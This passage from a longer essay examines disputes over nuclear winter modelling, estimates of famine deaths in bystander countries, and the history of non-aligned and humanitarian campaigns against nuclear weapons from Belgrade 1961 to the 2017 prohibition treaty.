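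The share of soot that rises is enough on its own to decide the outcome. The university researchers start with 6.25 Tg and assume that rain removes a fifth of it on the way up, which leaves 5 Tg. If only 6 percent got through, about 0.4 Tg would be left, less than a tenth as much.

Lawrence Livermore, the other laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons, got a result in between. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, Wagman and colleagues (2020) combined a detailed model of individual smoke plumes with a global climate model. According to ZME Science, they found that fires in dense cities would cool the Earth's surface by 1 to 1.5°C, about three times the effect of the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines, while fires in suburbs would have little or no effect. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about what the bombs would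 hit. The dense-city result is also close to the cooling of up to 1.5°C in Xia and colleagues' 5 Tg case.

Ross points out that since the 1980s, scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found severe effects, while those at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted them. Ross argues that the laboratories benefit from a strategy that keeps a first strike possible. The pattern is real, but the Livermore study doesn't fit it very well, and who pays a modeller isn't evidence of how high smoke rises.

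The argument has also been fiercest over the 5 Tg case, the war in which soot matters least to bystanders. Nearly all the hunger in that case came from closed borders. A war between the United States and Russia would involve far more weapons, and mostly larger ones, which start fires well beyond the area their blast flattens. Los Alamos's doubts about firestorms from 15-kilotonne bombs are less relevant to such a war, though its doubts about how much soot rises still matter somewhat.

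### What the National Academies could not settle

Congress had asked the National Academies for an independent review of every step from the explosions to the effects on society. The committee used classified information to assess the models of soot and dust, but did no modelling of its own. It did not say what any of its four scenarios, from a single explosion to 2,000 warheads, would do to the climate or the food supply. Its instructions excluded radioactive fallout.

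The National Academies committee concluded that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well once they know how much soot is in the air. They know much less about how states would use their weapons, how cities would burn, and how ecosystems, markets and governments would then respond. Because of these gaps, the committee judged that nobody could put precise figures on the consequences of any given war. It also mostly avoided saying which of the rival studies it found more credible.

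Its main recommendation was that American agencies should fund model comparisons, in which many teams run their own models on the same assumptions to see where the results differ. Climate scientists have long done this for global warming. More than a year later, none of the agencies had set up a research programme, according to Toon's summary of a lecture at Stanford University (CISAC, *The Science of Nuclear Winter*, 2026). Toon noted that scientists have written thousands of papers about the extinction of the dinosaurs but only tens about what a nuclear war might do to people.

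The committee could not calculate the risk, so its review does not support the claim that science has established the famine or the claim that science has debunked it. Nor did the committee find that the risk is small.

### The United Nations panel

Ireland and New Zealand proposed a wider study at the United Nations in October 2024. Two totals appear in press reports and official records because there were two votes. On 1 November the First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the draft by 144 votes to 3, with 30 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the reports of the First Committee* (2024). The full Assembly adopted it on 24 December by 136 votes to 3, with 29 abstentions and 25 states not voting.

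France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against it both times. In the committee, China voted in favour and the other five nuclear-armed states abstained, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*. The country-by-country list in the UN General Assembly's *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024) shows the same pattern in December, except that the United States did not vote. Among American allies, Germany, Italy, Japan and Canada voted in favour, while Poland, Spain and Türkiye abstained. Switzerland, Egypt, Indonesia, Argentina and Australia, the five countries whose food supply the last section compared, all voted yes.

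The resolution set up a panel of 21 scientists. The Secretary-General appointed them in 2025, and they serve in a personal capacity. The panel's remit is broader than the American committee's because it includes fallout and allows the panel to commission new studies and modelling. The chair is Ana María Cetto, a physicist at the National Autonomous University of Mexico. In *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto*, Cetto (2025) told the First Committee that the panel had formed three working groups. One covers explosions, fires and climate, another covers the direct harm to people, farming and ecosystems, and the third covers the knock-on effects on economies and governments.

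Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) describes a consultation on the panel's work with governments, scientists and campaigners in New York in April 2026. UNODA's *Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* (2026) listed further sessions in Geneva in September. In November, Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a collection of papers from an international organisation of scientists, still listed the panel among current efforts to update the science. The panel's final report is due before the General Assembly in 2027. It may narrow the disagreement about smoke, but it can hardly settle which cities a government would choose to bomb.

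### Does the complaint need certainty?

After a large nuclear war between the United States and Russia, a bystander country could face severe nuclear winter or something much milder. Xia and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of each outcome if we use their 150 Tg case for the severe one and their 5 Tg case for the milder one, with food trade stopped in both. Indonesia would have 122.7 million people without food in the severe case and none in the milder one. Switzerland would have 7.8 million, its whole population, in the severe case and 3.1 million in the milder one.

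If we count everyone without food as dying, which is a simplification, the expected number of deaths is the sum of each outcome's toll multiplied by its probability. For Switzerland, with a 10 percent chance of severe nuclear winter, that is 0.1 × 7.8 million plus 0.9 × 3.1 million, or about 3.6 million.

| Chance of severe nuclear winter, given war | Expected deaths, Indonesia | Expected deaths, Switzerland |
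|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 12.3 million (5 percent of population) | 3.6 million (46 percent) |
| 50 percent | 61.4 million (25 percent) | 5.5 million (70 percent) |
| 90 percent | 110.4 million (46 percent) | 7.3 million (94 percent) |

At 10 percent, the average Indonesian would still have about a one in twenty chance of dying in a war between two countries on other continents. That average combines a nine in ten chance that the soot would kill nobody in Indonesia with a one in ten chance that half the country would starve. Many people would try harder to avoid that gamble than to avoid a steady loss with the same average.

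A Swiss government could state most of its complaint without mentioning nuclear winter, but an Indonesian government would need it to support most of its figures. Raising the chance of severe winter from 10 to 90 percent multiplies Indonesia's expected deaths by nine but only doubles Switzerland's, because Switzerland is in serious trouble as soon as trade stops.

These figures all assume that a war has begun. If the chance of war were an illustrative 1 in 1,000 a year, and the chance of a severe winter after it were 10 percent, Indonesia's expected deaths would be about 12,000 a year. If a sceptic put the chance of a severe winter at 1 percent, the figure would be about 1,200. The complaint weakens steadily as the probability falls, with no threshold at which it suddenly fails.

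Some parts of the complaint don't depend on how likely nuclear winter is. Whether the chance is 10 percent or 90 percent, Indonesians did not agree to the risk, cannot end it and put no comparable risk on Americans or Russians. Even at 10 percent, they have good reason to want a say in the matter, honest information about the danger and a plan for feeding themselves.

Other claims do fail at 10 percent, including the claim that a large war would, on average, kill more people in bystander countries than in attacked ones. In the 150 Tg case, about 3,200 million people go without food in countries that are not bombed, so a 10 percent chance gives 320 million expected deaths. The attacked countries would lose 360 million people to the bombs alone, and about 540 million on average once famine is included. Leaving aside deaths from lost trade, bystanders make up the majority of expected deaths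 only if the chance of severe winter is above about 25 percent.

Sagan's strategic argument also depends on nuclear winter being likely. He held that even an unanswered first strike would be suicidal, because smoke from the victim's cities would ruin the attacker's own harvests. Robock and Toon later called this "self-assured destruction". A 90 percent chance of it should stop any sane leader, but one who already expected to lose everything might accept a 10 percent chance. The complaint depends less on high odds, because it is about what a war would do to other people, not whether the attacker would be deterred.

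### Who should have to prove what?

Someone who makes a serious accusation normally has to prove it, and there is a case for applying that rule here. TTAPS overstated the cooling. Some of the scientists involved also want political results. Robock, for example, said in *UN to conduct new study of the broad impacts of nuclear war* (Diaz-Maurin, 2024) that the UN report would speed up adoption of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. A government that believes its survival depends on those weapons will not give them up because of a disputed model of smoke.

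But the nuclear-armed states created the risk, and they hold much of the evidence. How much would burn depends on the targets, and Indonesia cannot look up American or Russian target lists. The nuclear-armed governments may also prefer not to know how serious the risk is. Christopher Yeaw, of a research institute that US Strategic Command sponsors, told the National Academies committee in 2023 that the United States should avoid seeming so worried about the environment that Russia and China think it "self-deterred". This may be sound strategy, but it also gives the people best placed to investigate a reason to find little risk.

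Asking the states that own nuclear weapons to prove that their arsenals are safe for bystanders would go too far. No possible test could show that 2,000 warheads would not harm Indonesia's harvest, so the demand would amount to requiring disarmament. It would be fairer to ask these states to pay for research that could reduce the uncertainty and publish what they can. Until they do, they should not treat the uncertainty as a reason to carry on as before. Some of the research is ordinary work. Toon suggests using satellite measurements of buildings to improve the estimates of fuel, sampling wildfire smoke from aircraft, and measuring the smoke from burning buildings, which nobody has yet done.

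## How did non-aligned governments state the complaint?

Non-aligned governments were complaining about the nuclear danger more than twenty years before the idea of nuclear winter appeared. They argued that a few states could destroy everyone, that other countries had no say, and that the arms race used up money the poor badly needed. Nuclear winter later gave them a physical reason to say that distance and neutrality would not save them. Their critics answered that some of these governments had their own nuclear programmes, alliances and voters to consider.

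### Belgrade, 1961

The first non-aligned summit opened in Belgrade on 1 September 1961. East Germany had begun building the Berlin Wall less than three weeks earlier, and the superpowers were threatening each other over the city. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, had just announced that his country would resume nuclear testing. The New Zealand newspaper The Press remarked in *The "Neutral Summit" In Belgrade* (1961) that radioactive fallout "is no respecter of neutral peoples".

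The leaders of the 25 countries sent a short appeal to Khrushchev and President Kennedy. They accepted that the great powers would decide between war and peace, but pointed out that "the consequences affect the entire world", so all nations had an interest in how those powers behaved. *Belgrade*, Jack's pamphlet for an American disarmament group, reprints the appeal with the longer declaration that the leaders also adopted. In the declaration they went further, arguing that since none of them could stay "unaffected by or indifferent to these issues", they should help to settle them. They wanted non-aligned countries to be represented at every future disarmament conference and on the inspection teams. They also asked for a treaty banning nuclear tests and, until then, a return to the pause in testing that Khrushchev had just ended.

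Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, and Kwame Nkrumah, the president of Ghana, took a letter from the conference to Moscow. According to the Soviet minutes, in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961), Khrushchev called anyone who would attack the Soviet Union suicidal. Nehru replied that suicide was bad enough, but worse when the suicidal person "unleashes forces that can annihilate others" who do not want to die. Khrushchev agreed entirely, saying that a man had the right to shoot himself but not to kill millions of people by doing it.

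Khrushchev gave up nothing by agreeing. He then said that the meeting with Kennedy requested in the letter would probably be useless. He suggested that the non-aligned countries recognise East Germany instead, and told his visitors that they had "a controlling share of the stock" and should use it to pressure Washington.

The presidents of Indonesia and Mali took the same message to Washington. Kennedy (1961), in *Letter to the Presidents of Indonesia and Mali*, accepted that their peoples had "a vital stake in the maintenance of the peace". He blamed the crisis on the Soviet Union and preferred existing diplomatic channels. He did offer one thing they had asked for, a role for non-aligned countries in inspections and broad disarmament talks under the American proposals. But he added that their principles would help if applied "in a truly neutral and objective manner".

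Kennedy had a point, because the conference had asked everyone to stop testing but had not criticised the Soviet Union for starting again. Jack, the only American with official observer status there, called this a "curious and dismaying double standard", though he didn't think the conference was pro-Soviet. No leader had directly praised the tests. Many delegates cared more about colonial rule than about Berlin, and Algeria, one of the 25, was still fighting France for independence. *American reactions to Indonesia's role in the Belgrade Conference* finds that the most conspicuous theme of the meeting was the tension between easing the Cold War and attacking colonialism.

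Complaining could also put American aid at risk. During the conference, Kennedy signed the foreign aid bill and said the government should pay particular attention to countries "who have our view of the world". Jack mentions reports that Washington was reconsidering its aid to Yugoslavia and Ghana because of how their presidents had behaved in Belgrade. Yet both superpowers wanted the non-aligned countries' approval, more than their advice. Later that month, Kennedy cited the conference at the United Nations in support of inspected disarmament, and a day later the Soviet foreign minister cited it in support of recognising East Germany.

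### India and the unequal treaty

India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, arguing that it divided the world into nuclear "haves" and "have-nots". *'At last, our voice is heard in the world'* (Karamouzi, 2019), a history of a later peace initiative, explains India's objection. Indian officials distinguished between "horizontal" proliferation, in which more countries get nuclear weapons, and "vertical" proliferation, in which nuclear-armed countries build more. The treaty strictly limited horizontal proliferation but left vertical proliferation to future talks. A representative of the Indian foreign ministry described the treaty's aim as "disarming the unarmed".

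Events supported the charge of unequal treatment. The countries without nuclear weapons agreed at once not to build them and accepted inspectors, while the world's stockpile kept growing until 1986.

Unequal treatment and danger are different complaints, and they can call for opposite remedies. If the objection to the treaty is that it allows five states to have the bomb and forbids the others, one remedy is to let every state have it. That would be fairer in a sense, but it would give bystanders more wars to fear. Indonesia, for example, would be no safer if India had the same rights as China.

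India also had its own reason to stress equality. China had tested its first bomb in 1964, two years after beating India in a border war. Indian officials said that because of the Chinese programme they would keep the nuclear option open unless the treaty led to total nuclear disarmament. The equality argument therefore suited India, which thought it might need nuclear weapons, as well as governments that wanted protection from them.

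### New Delhi, 1983

In March 1983 nearly a hundred members of the Non-Aligned Movement met in New Delhi, with India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, as chair. In their declaration, which the United Nations (1983) circulated, the leaders found it unacceptable that the survival of mankind "should be held hostage" to the security interests of a handful of nuclear-weapon states. They also wrote that disarmament was "no longer a moral issue" but one of survival, although their objection to being held hostage was itself a moral one.

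The comparison with hostages fits the people of Leningrad better than it fits Indonesians. The United States threatened Soviet cities with missiles to restrain the Soviet government, so the people living there were hostages. Nobody hoped to restrain the Soviet government by threatening Indonesians, who were bystanders endangered by other countries' weapons.

The leaders in New Delhi also argued that the arms race was hurting their countries in peacetime. By their count, the industrial countries did more than three-quarters of the world's military spending. They argued that this spending had driven up inflation and budget deficits, which led rich countries to cut aid and buy less from poor ones. The poor countries' debts then became harder to pay. Part of this is plausible, but the leaders gave no figures for how much of the damage came from military spending. Oil prices and high interest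 rates also contributed a good deal to the recession of the early 1980s.

The non-aligned governments demanded a ban on using nuclear weapons or threatening to use them, a freeze on building more, and a treaty against testing. They also wanted the states with nuclear weapons to guarantee that they would never attack a country that had none. These demands took up only a few pages of a long document that also dealt with Namibia, Palestine, Korea and many other subjects.

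### Six leaders and a network of legislators

The next attempt was much smaller and dealt almost entirely with disarmament. It began with Parliamentarians for World Order, a network of more than 600 legislators in 33 countries. Karamouzi writes that from mid-1983 its officers secretly travelled the world with draft texts, looking for heads of government who would sign. They first called the plan "The Middle Power Initiative". A middle power is an influential state that is not one of the leading rivals.

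The six leaders who agreed were Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina, Andreas Papandreou of Greece, Indira Gandhi of India, Miguel de la Madrid of Mexico, Olof Palme of Sweden and Julius Nyerere of Tanzania. Only Argentina, India and Tanzania belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement. Mexico had sent an observer to the movement's New Delhi summit, neutral Sweden had attended as a guest, and Greece was a member of NATO.

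Their joint statement of 22 May 1984 launched what became known as the Six Nation Initiative. *Non-aligned nations urge disarmament* (Pendergrast, 1984) reports their central claim, that a nuclear war would endanger their own peoples as much as those of the nuclear-armed countries. The leaders accepted that preventing a catastrophe was mainly the job of the nuclear-armed states, but they thought the problem "too important to be left to those states alone". They called on all five recognised nuclear powers to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them, and then to make substantial cuts.

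The parliamentarians also suggested a different way to negotiate. Usually, each superpower made a proposal and waited for the other to give way. Under their plan, a group of experts would write a single draft, send it to all the nuclear powers for comments, revise it, and send it round again, while the six leaders encouraged agreement. No government would have to accept a proposal written by its rival. This was a more practical use for outsiders than another resolution, but it would work only if both superpowers wanted an agreement and were stuck on who should move first.

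In 1984 the superpowers were further apart than that. NATO had recently begun to deploy new American missiles in western Europe, partly in answer to the Soviet SS-20 missiles already in place. A freeze at that point would have stopped the American deployment and left the SS-20s where they were, and the American government opposed any freeze. In *Letter dated 1 June 1984 from the Permanent Representative*, Troyanovsky (1984) sent the United Nations the Soviet reply that the six leaders' ideas followed "the very same trend" as Moscow's proposals.

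Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, said that arms cuts had to be balanced and that nobody could be sure of verifying a freeze. Pierre Trudeau of Canada, who had led a peace mission of his own, told the Canadian parliament that people had expected or hoped he would sign the statement. He broadly agreed with it, but thought some details would be hard to accept unless President Reagan changed his policies.

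### What the Delhi Declaration claimed

Indira Gandhi's bodyguards murdered her in October 1984. Her son and successor, Rajiv Gandhi, brought the group together in New Delhi, where the leaders issued the Delhi Declaration on 28 January 1985. The full text is in the United Nations' *Letter dated 30 January 1985 from the representatives of Argentina, Greece, India* (1985). The declaration is the fullest statement of the complaint from these years, and it combines four distinct claims.

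The leaders' first complaint was about consent. They wrote that over forty years every nation and every person had "lost ultimate control over their own life and death", and that this control now belonged to "a small group of men and machines in cities far away". They compared mankind to an innocent prisoner in a death cell.

Read literally, the complaint also applies to Americans and Russians, since ordinary citizens in neither country could have stopped a launch. But Americans, unlike Argentines, could at least vote for a US president with a different policy. Many of the people said to have "lost" control also had little to lose, and nuclear weapons made their existing powerlessness much more dangerous. In 1939, for example, the British viceroy took India into the Second World War without consulting its elected politicians.

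The claim about distribution is that some states create a danger that all states have to live with. The leaders assigned the nuclear-weapon states "a particular responsibility" for the arms race, while the peril extended to all nations. They did not claim that bystanders would suffer more than the countries at war. The complaint requires only that one group create a risk that another shares.

They also called for a struggle for "the right to live, for ourselves and for future generations". This right covers people whom the argument from consent leaves out. Nobody can ask future generations for their consent, and a government that joins a nuclear alliance can hardly give it for them. On this view, a Greek child has as strong a claim as a Tanzanian one, even though Greece had joined NATO. But a right to live cannot be a right to face no risk from other people, since that would forbid building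 a dam above a town. The leaders did not explain how much risk the right allows.

Their last claim was about waste. The world was spending about $1.5 million a minute on weapons (nearly $800 billion a year), they wrote, while two-thirds of its people lived in poverty. This argument holds even if nuclear deterrence prevents every war, because the money is spent either way. But most of it went on conventional forces, so nuclear disarmament would have saved only a fraction, and nothing obliged the rich countries to spend the savings on the poor. Greece itself was spending 6.7 percent of its national income on defence, mainly for fear of Turkey.

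### What nuclear winter added

The claim that a nuclear war would endanger everyone was already old by 1985. It appears in the Belgrade appeal. In *Declaración conjunta* (1984), the Spanish text of the six leaders' first statement, Alfonsín, Papandreou and colleagues warned that even a war using part of the arsenals would bring death and destruction to all peoples. They did not say how, and they did not mention the TTAPS paper, which had come out five months earlier.

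At Delhi, the governments explained how a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere might affect countries as far away as Tanzania and Argentina. They wrote that recent studies indicated that even a limited nuclear war would bring on an "arctic nuclear winter". This would put all nations in unprecedented peril, "even those far removed from the nuclear explosions".

Nuclear winter also weakened two protections for non-aligned countries. The first was non-alignment itself, since a country that refused to host foreign bases gave the superpowers less reason to bomb it, but the smoke would still reach it. The second was the guarantee demanded by the New Delhi summit in 1983, that nuclear powers would not attack countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union could have kept that promise and still, by fighting each other, ruined the harvest in every country it covered. A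 country that could not protect itself by staying out of the superpowers' conflict had a stronger case for a say in how they conducted it.

The leaders overstated the science when they wrote that a limited war "would" cause a nuclear winter. They also wrote that it might leave "a darkened, frozen planet". Within two years, better models predicted considerably less cooling.

The new danger hardly changed what the leaders asked for. They repeated their call for a freeze and named two steps as urgent, a complete ban on nuclear tests and a ban on weapons in space. Neither ban would have removed any warheads or reduced the smoke from a nuclear war. The argument was that the nuclear powers would find it harder to develop new weapons without tests, and that an arms race in space would undermine existing treaties. The leaders did not ask for food reserves, compensation or a seat at the superpowers'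 upcoming arms talks in Geneva. They asked only that the two governments keep other countries informed, which was much less than the Belgrade conference had wanted.

### The offer to check a test ban

Western governments had objected that nobody could verify a freeze, a problem that outsiders could help address. The six leaders proposed that the superpowers stop all tests for twelve months, and offered to verify the halt themselves. Karamouzi traces these proposals to the Delhi Declaration, but the declaration contains neither and refers only to "adequate and non-discriminatory measures of verification".

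The offer became more definite in August 1986, when the leaders met at Ixtapa in Mexico. It concerned underground tests, since the superpowers had agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the air, in space and under water. Underground explosions shake the ground, and instruments near a test site can detect smaller explosions than distant instruments can. The six countries therefore offered to set up, staff and pay for monitoring stations inside both the United States and the Soviet Union. Rajiv Gandhi argued that the group had the geographical reach, the technical skill and the "independence of bloc rivalries" to do the job. Each superpower had less reason to distrust inspectors from Sweden or Mexico than inspectors from the other superpower.

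The most original part of the initiative was the bystanders' offer to do some work, at their own expense, that would make it harder to refuse. The leaders knew they could not force anyone to accept.

The Soviet Union had stopped testing on its own in August 1985 and was urging the United States to do the same. It politely welcomed the six countries' offer to monitor but preferred a simple moratorium on tests by anyone. The French government doubted that the six had the means to check. The Reagan administration wanted to continue testing to develop new warheads and keep the old ones reliable, and better monitoring would not have removed those reasons.

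### Were these the right governments to complain?

Greece was the easiest member of the group to criticise, because it belonged to NATO and hosted American bases and nuclear warheads. Papandreou answered that "NATO is a democracy" and that its members had the right to disagree. That is a fair defence of his right to speak, but Greece was not a bystander in the way Tanzania was. It had chosen an alliance that relied on nuclear weapons, and under Papandreou it renewed the agreement on the bases and quietly dropped the demand that the warheads leave.

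Papandreou also had domestic reasons for campaigning. He had come to power in 1981 with a programme hostile to NATO, but found that leaving the alliance was too risky because of Greece's quarrel with Turkey. Karamouzi shows that the peace campaign let him satisfy anti-American voters and hold off the Greek Communist Party without endangering the country's security. Such mixed motives are common in what governments say about foreign affairs and don't make a claim false, but they may help explain why the group chose demands that required so little of its own members.

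Western governments found it "even hypocritical", in Karamouzi's words, that Argentina, India and Tanzania had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nyerere answered that Tanzania was in no position to build a bomb, but Argentina and India could not say the same. India relied on its argument that the treaty was unfair, but it did not promise not to build nuclear weapons, which it could have done while still objecting to the treaty.

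India had also exploded a nuclear device, in May 1974. The government called it a peaceful explosion, meant for uses such as mining, but the physics is the same as for a bomb, and Pakistan had good reason to see it as a threat. By 1985 India was well on the way to being able to put other countries at risk, which damaged its standing to complain about others doing so.

India's hypocrisy did not make the complaint wrong. If a war between the superpowers would have starved Tanzanians, it would have done so whether or not India had exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert. Supporters of the initiative even saw India's nuclear skills as an advantage. Argentina, India and Sweden were all technically able to make nuclear weapons, so nobody could dismiss the group as "a protest of the powerless". Mexico and Tanzania, which had the cleanest records, would probably have got the least attention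 on their own.

The critics had a better case when they asked whom the campaign would influence. The leaders wrote at Delhi that disarmament could succeed only with "an informed public applying strong pressure on Governments". Three days later, in Athens, four of them met about fifty campaigners, politicians and intellectuals to help build that pressure. But voters could put pressure on Reagan and Thatcher in a way that nobody could on the Soviet leaders. The British Foreign Office expected Moscow to value any initiative that supported its own positions, especially one backed by a NATO member. Papandreou strengthened the critics' case by blaming the arms race on Reagan's "emotional desire" for military superiority while attributing Soviet behaviour to fear. The Delhi Declaration itself does not blame one superpower more than the other.

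In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, which abolished their land-based intermediate-range missiles, including the SS-20s and the new American missiles in Europe. The six governments claimed to have played a crucial part, mostly by influencing public opinion. Karamouzi thinks it "quite a stretch" to say that the initiative caused the breakthrough, but credits it with informing parliaments and the public and bringing smaller states into the discussion. That judgment seems right, because Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had strong reasons of their own to make a deal, and the treaty did not include the group's two most urgent requests, on tests and on space weapons.

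By June 1989 the group was making more modest claims. In *Letter from the Permanent Representatives of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden*, Delpech, Montaño and colleagues (1989) forwarded a fifth-anniversary statement in which the six governments claimed only to have seen "a more conducive climate" come about. A complete test ban was still their first priority, and they had decided that they could best continue the work through the United Nations.

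### The scientists' report and five replies

In December 1985 the United Nations General Assembly asked for a study of what nuclear war would do to the climate and to society. A budget crisis delayed it for a year, and the *Study on the climatic and other global effects of nuclear war* came out in May 1988. Its eleven experts included an American, a Russian and a Chinese scientist, as well as members from Egypt, Togo and Venezuela, and all of them agreed to the text.

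The experts found that a major war in the northern summer could, within two weeks, cool land in the northern mid-latitudes by an average of 5 to 20°C, and places deep inside the continents by considerably more. Recent work suggested that rainfall over land might fall by as much as 80 percent in temperate and tropical regions. The experts thought there was "conclusive" evidence that such a war would carry a high risk of disrupting the global environment. The direct effects could kill hundreds of millions of people and the indirect effects billions, with starvation threatening "both targeted and non-targeted nations". Countries outside the war would also suffer from the collapse of trade, transport and finance.

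The experts mostly avoided the term "nuclear winter" because freezing conditions would not cover most of the planet. This corrected the Delhi Declaration's "frozen planet", but the experts supported its claim about remote countries. "Conclusive" was a strong word for a field with so many open questions, but they applied it to a high risk, not to any particular amount of cooling.

In December 1988 the General Assembly invited every member state to send its views on the study by the following September. Five of the 159 members replied, and the United Nations' *Climatic effects of nuclear war, including nuclear winter* (1989) reprints their answers. None came from a state with nuclear weapons or from the six countries of the initiative.

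Egypt was the only non-aligned country to answer. It welcomed what it saw as near unanimity among scientists and suggested that the Secretary-General keep governments informed of new findings. Three Soviet allies also answered. Bulgaria mostly repeated the science, and Czechoslovakia devoted much of its reply to praising Soviet disarmament proposals. Poland wrote that no state would escape the effects, even if the fighting stayed within a small part of the northern hemisphere.

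Governments often ignore such requests, so the silence may not mean much. Relations between the superpowers had also improved, so the danger must have seemed less pressing than in 1985. But these governments had been asking for a say for almost thirty years, and when the United Nations invited them to comment on the best evidence they had ever had, nearly all of them missed the deadline.

Finland, a neutral country with a long Soviet border, sent the most careful answer. Its government doubted that anyone could validly predict the global effects of a nuclear war, and thought the most pessimistic estimates had no solid scientific basis. But it considered grave effects on the climate probable. It concluded that preventing nuclear war was "a common concern of all nations", since such a war might seriously damage countries that were not fighting.

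## What did the humanitarian-impact movement add?

From about 2010, the humanitarian-impact movement, a group of governments, Red Cross organisations and campaigners, approached nuclear disarmament by asking what a nuclear explosion would do to people and who could help them afterwards. Diplomats had long argued instead about how to keep the nuclear-armed states from attacking each other. The movement's answers made the complaint of bystander countries harder to dismiss. In 2017 it also won the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which bans nuclear weapons for the states that join it, though no nuclear-armed state has joined.

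The new question also changed who could speak with authority. Judging whether an arsenal would survive a first strike takes secret information that military planners have, so a diplomat from Costa Rica has little to add. But doctors and relief workers can judge whether a city's hospitals could treat tens of thousands of burn patients, and any government can check their answer. The Hiroshima bomb killed or injured about nine in ten of the city's doctors and nurses.

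In 2010 the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), including its five nuclear powers, expressed "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons". Campaigners already had a model in the bans on landmines and cluster bombs, which governments agreed in 1997 and 2008. Those campaigns had focused on injuries to civilians and gone ahead without the largest military powers. In April 2013, 80 countries complained in a joint statement that nuclear diplomacy had consistently ignored the human consequences, even though these were the reason the NPT existed. Norway, Denmark, Iceland and Luxembourg signed the statement despite belonging to NATO. *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a collection of diplomatic documents, reprints it.

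### Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna

Norway hosted the first conference on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons in Oslo in March 2013, attended by 127 states. Mexico hosted the second in Nayarit in February 2014, with 146 states, including India and Pakistan. The five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT did not attend either conference. According to a commentary from the European Leadership Network, a think tank, they called the initiative a distraction that could undermine the NPT.

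In December 2014, 158 states attended the third conference, in Vienna. The United States and Britain sent official delegations for the first time, India and Pakistan attended again, and China sent an observer delegation, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Humanitarian Conference* (2014). The other nuclear-armed states, Russia, France, Israel and North Korea, stayed away.

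The host country's chair summed up each conference. The chair in Oslo thought it unlikely that any state or international body could cope with the immediate emergency after a single nuclear explosion, and said it might be impossible to build the capacity to do so. The chair in Nayarit stated both points as fact. The chair in Vienna thought such a capacity unlikely ever to exist, but said preparation could still help, for instance after a terrorist attack with a crude bomb. The lack of response capacity was the movement's most solid finding. It concerns one bomb on one city, so it doesn't depend on the disputed question of how much soot reaches the stratosphere.

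The chairs had weaker support for their conclusion that the effects of "a nuclear weapon detonation" would cross borders and could be global. Fallout from one bomb might well reach a neighbouring country, and the loss of a major port would disrupt trade far away. But ruining the world's harvests would require a war with many explosions, not one burning city. In their summaries, the chairs moved from a single detonation to a war without saying so.

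The chairs of the first three conferences said little about famine. Those in Nayarit and Vienna listed food security among the subjects discussed, and the Nayarit chair added that the poor would suffer most, but none of the three gave figures or mentioned nuclear winter. The chair of a fourth conference, in Vienna in June 2022, wrote that nuclear winter would probably affect the whole globe even after a limited regional war and cause "deadly starvation in many parts of the world". That claim was too confident, since Los Alamos had found no nuclear winter after such a war.

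The 2014 Vienna conference examined accidents in more depth. The chair pointed to human error and cyberattacks in the networks that control nuclear weapons, and to weapons being kept ready for rapid launch. In September 1983, for example, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Deterrence is meant to discourage a deliberate attack, but it offers no protection against a government that wrongly believes an attack has already begun.

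The chair concluded that even a low probability of a nuclear explosion was unacceptable because the consequences would be so bad. Part of the case is that a low yearly risk adds up. If the chance of an explosion were 1 in 1,000 each year, the chance of at least one in a century would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10 percent. At 1 in 100 a year, it would be about 63 percent. These rates are only illustrations, and the calculation assumes that the yearly risk stays constant. Governments can reduce it by taking weapons off alert, as the chair urged. The chair's summary also does not weigh the risk of a nuclear explosion against the risk that a world without nuclear weapons might have more large conventional wars.

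### From the Austrian pledge to a treaty

The chair of the Nayarit conference, Juan Manuel Gómez Robledo of Mexico, wanted a treaty. He argued that in the past states had outlawed weapons first and eliminated them afterwards, and he called Nayarit "a point of no return". This conclusion was his own, and many of the states present thought it too early to discuss a ban, according to the European Leadership Network's commentary.

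Austria avoided the same difficulty in Vienna by issuing a pledge in its own name, which no other government had to agree to. Austria promised to help "fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons". Treaties already banned biological and chemical weapons for every state that joined them, but no treaty did the same for nuclear weapons, since the NPT made an exception for five states. Austria also asked the nuclear-armed states to take some of their weapons off alert and put them into storage in the meantime.

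The American delegation accepted most of the facts. It told the conference that the United States was reducing its arsenal because it understood what nuclear weapons do, and that it wanted to extend "the nearly 70 year record of non-use". It opposed a ban and any fixed timetable for disarmament. By then the two sides largely agreed on the effects of a nuclear explosion, but disagreed about whether keeping the weapons or giving them up was the better way to prevent one.

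Two statements at the 2015 NPT review conference show where governments divided. Austria spoke for 159 countries, which declared that nuclear weapons must never be used again, "under any circumstances". Two days later Australia spoke for 26 countries, mostly American allies, which declared that "nuclear war must never occur" and that there were "no short cuts" to disarmament. The wording matters because a country that relies on an ally's nuclear deterrent needs that ally to be willing to use nuclear weapons in some circumstances. Finland, Georgia, Iceland and Japan signed both statements.

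All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the 2017 United Nations negotiations on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW). On 7 July, 122 states voted for the treaty. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against it, and Singapore abstained. Honduras became the fiftieth state to ratify the treaty on 24 October 2020, which brought it into force 90 days later, on 22 January 2021.

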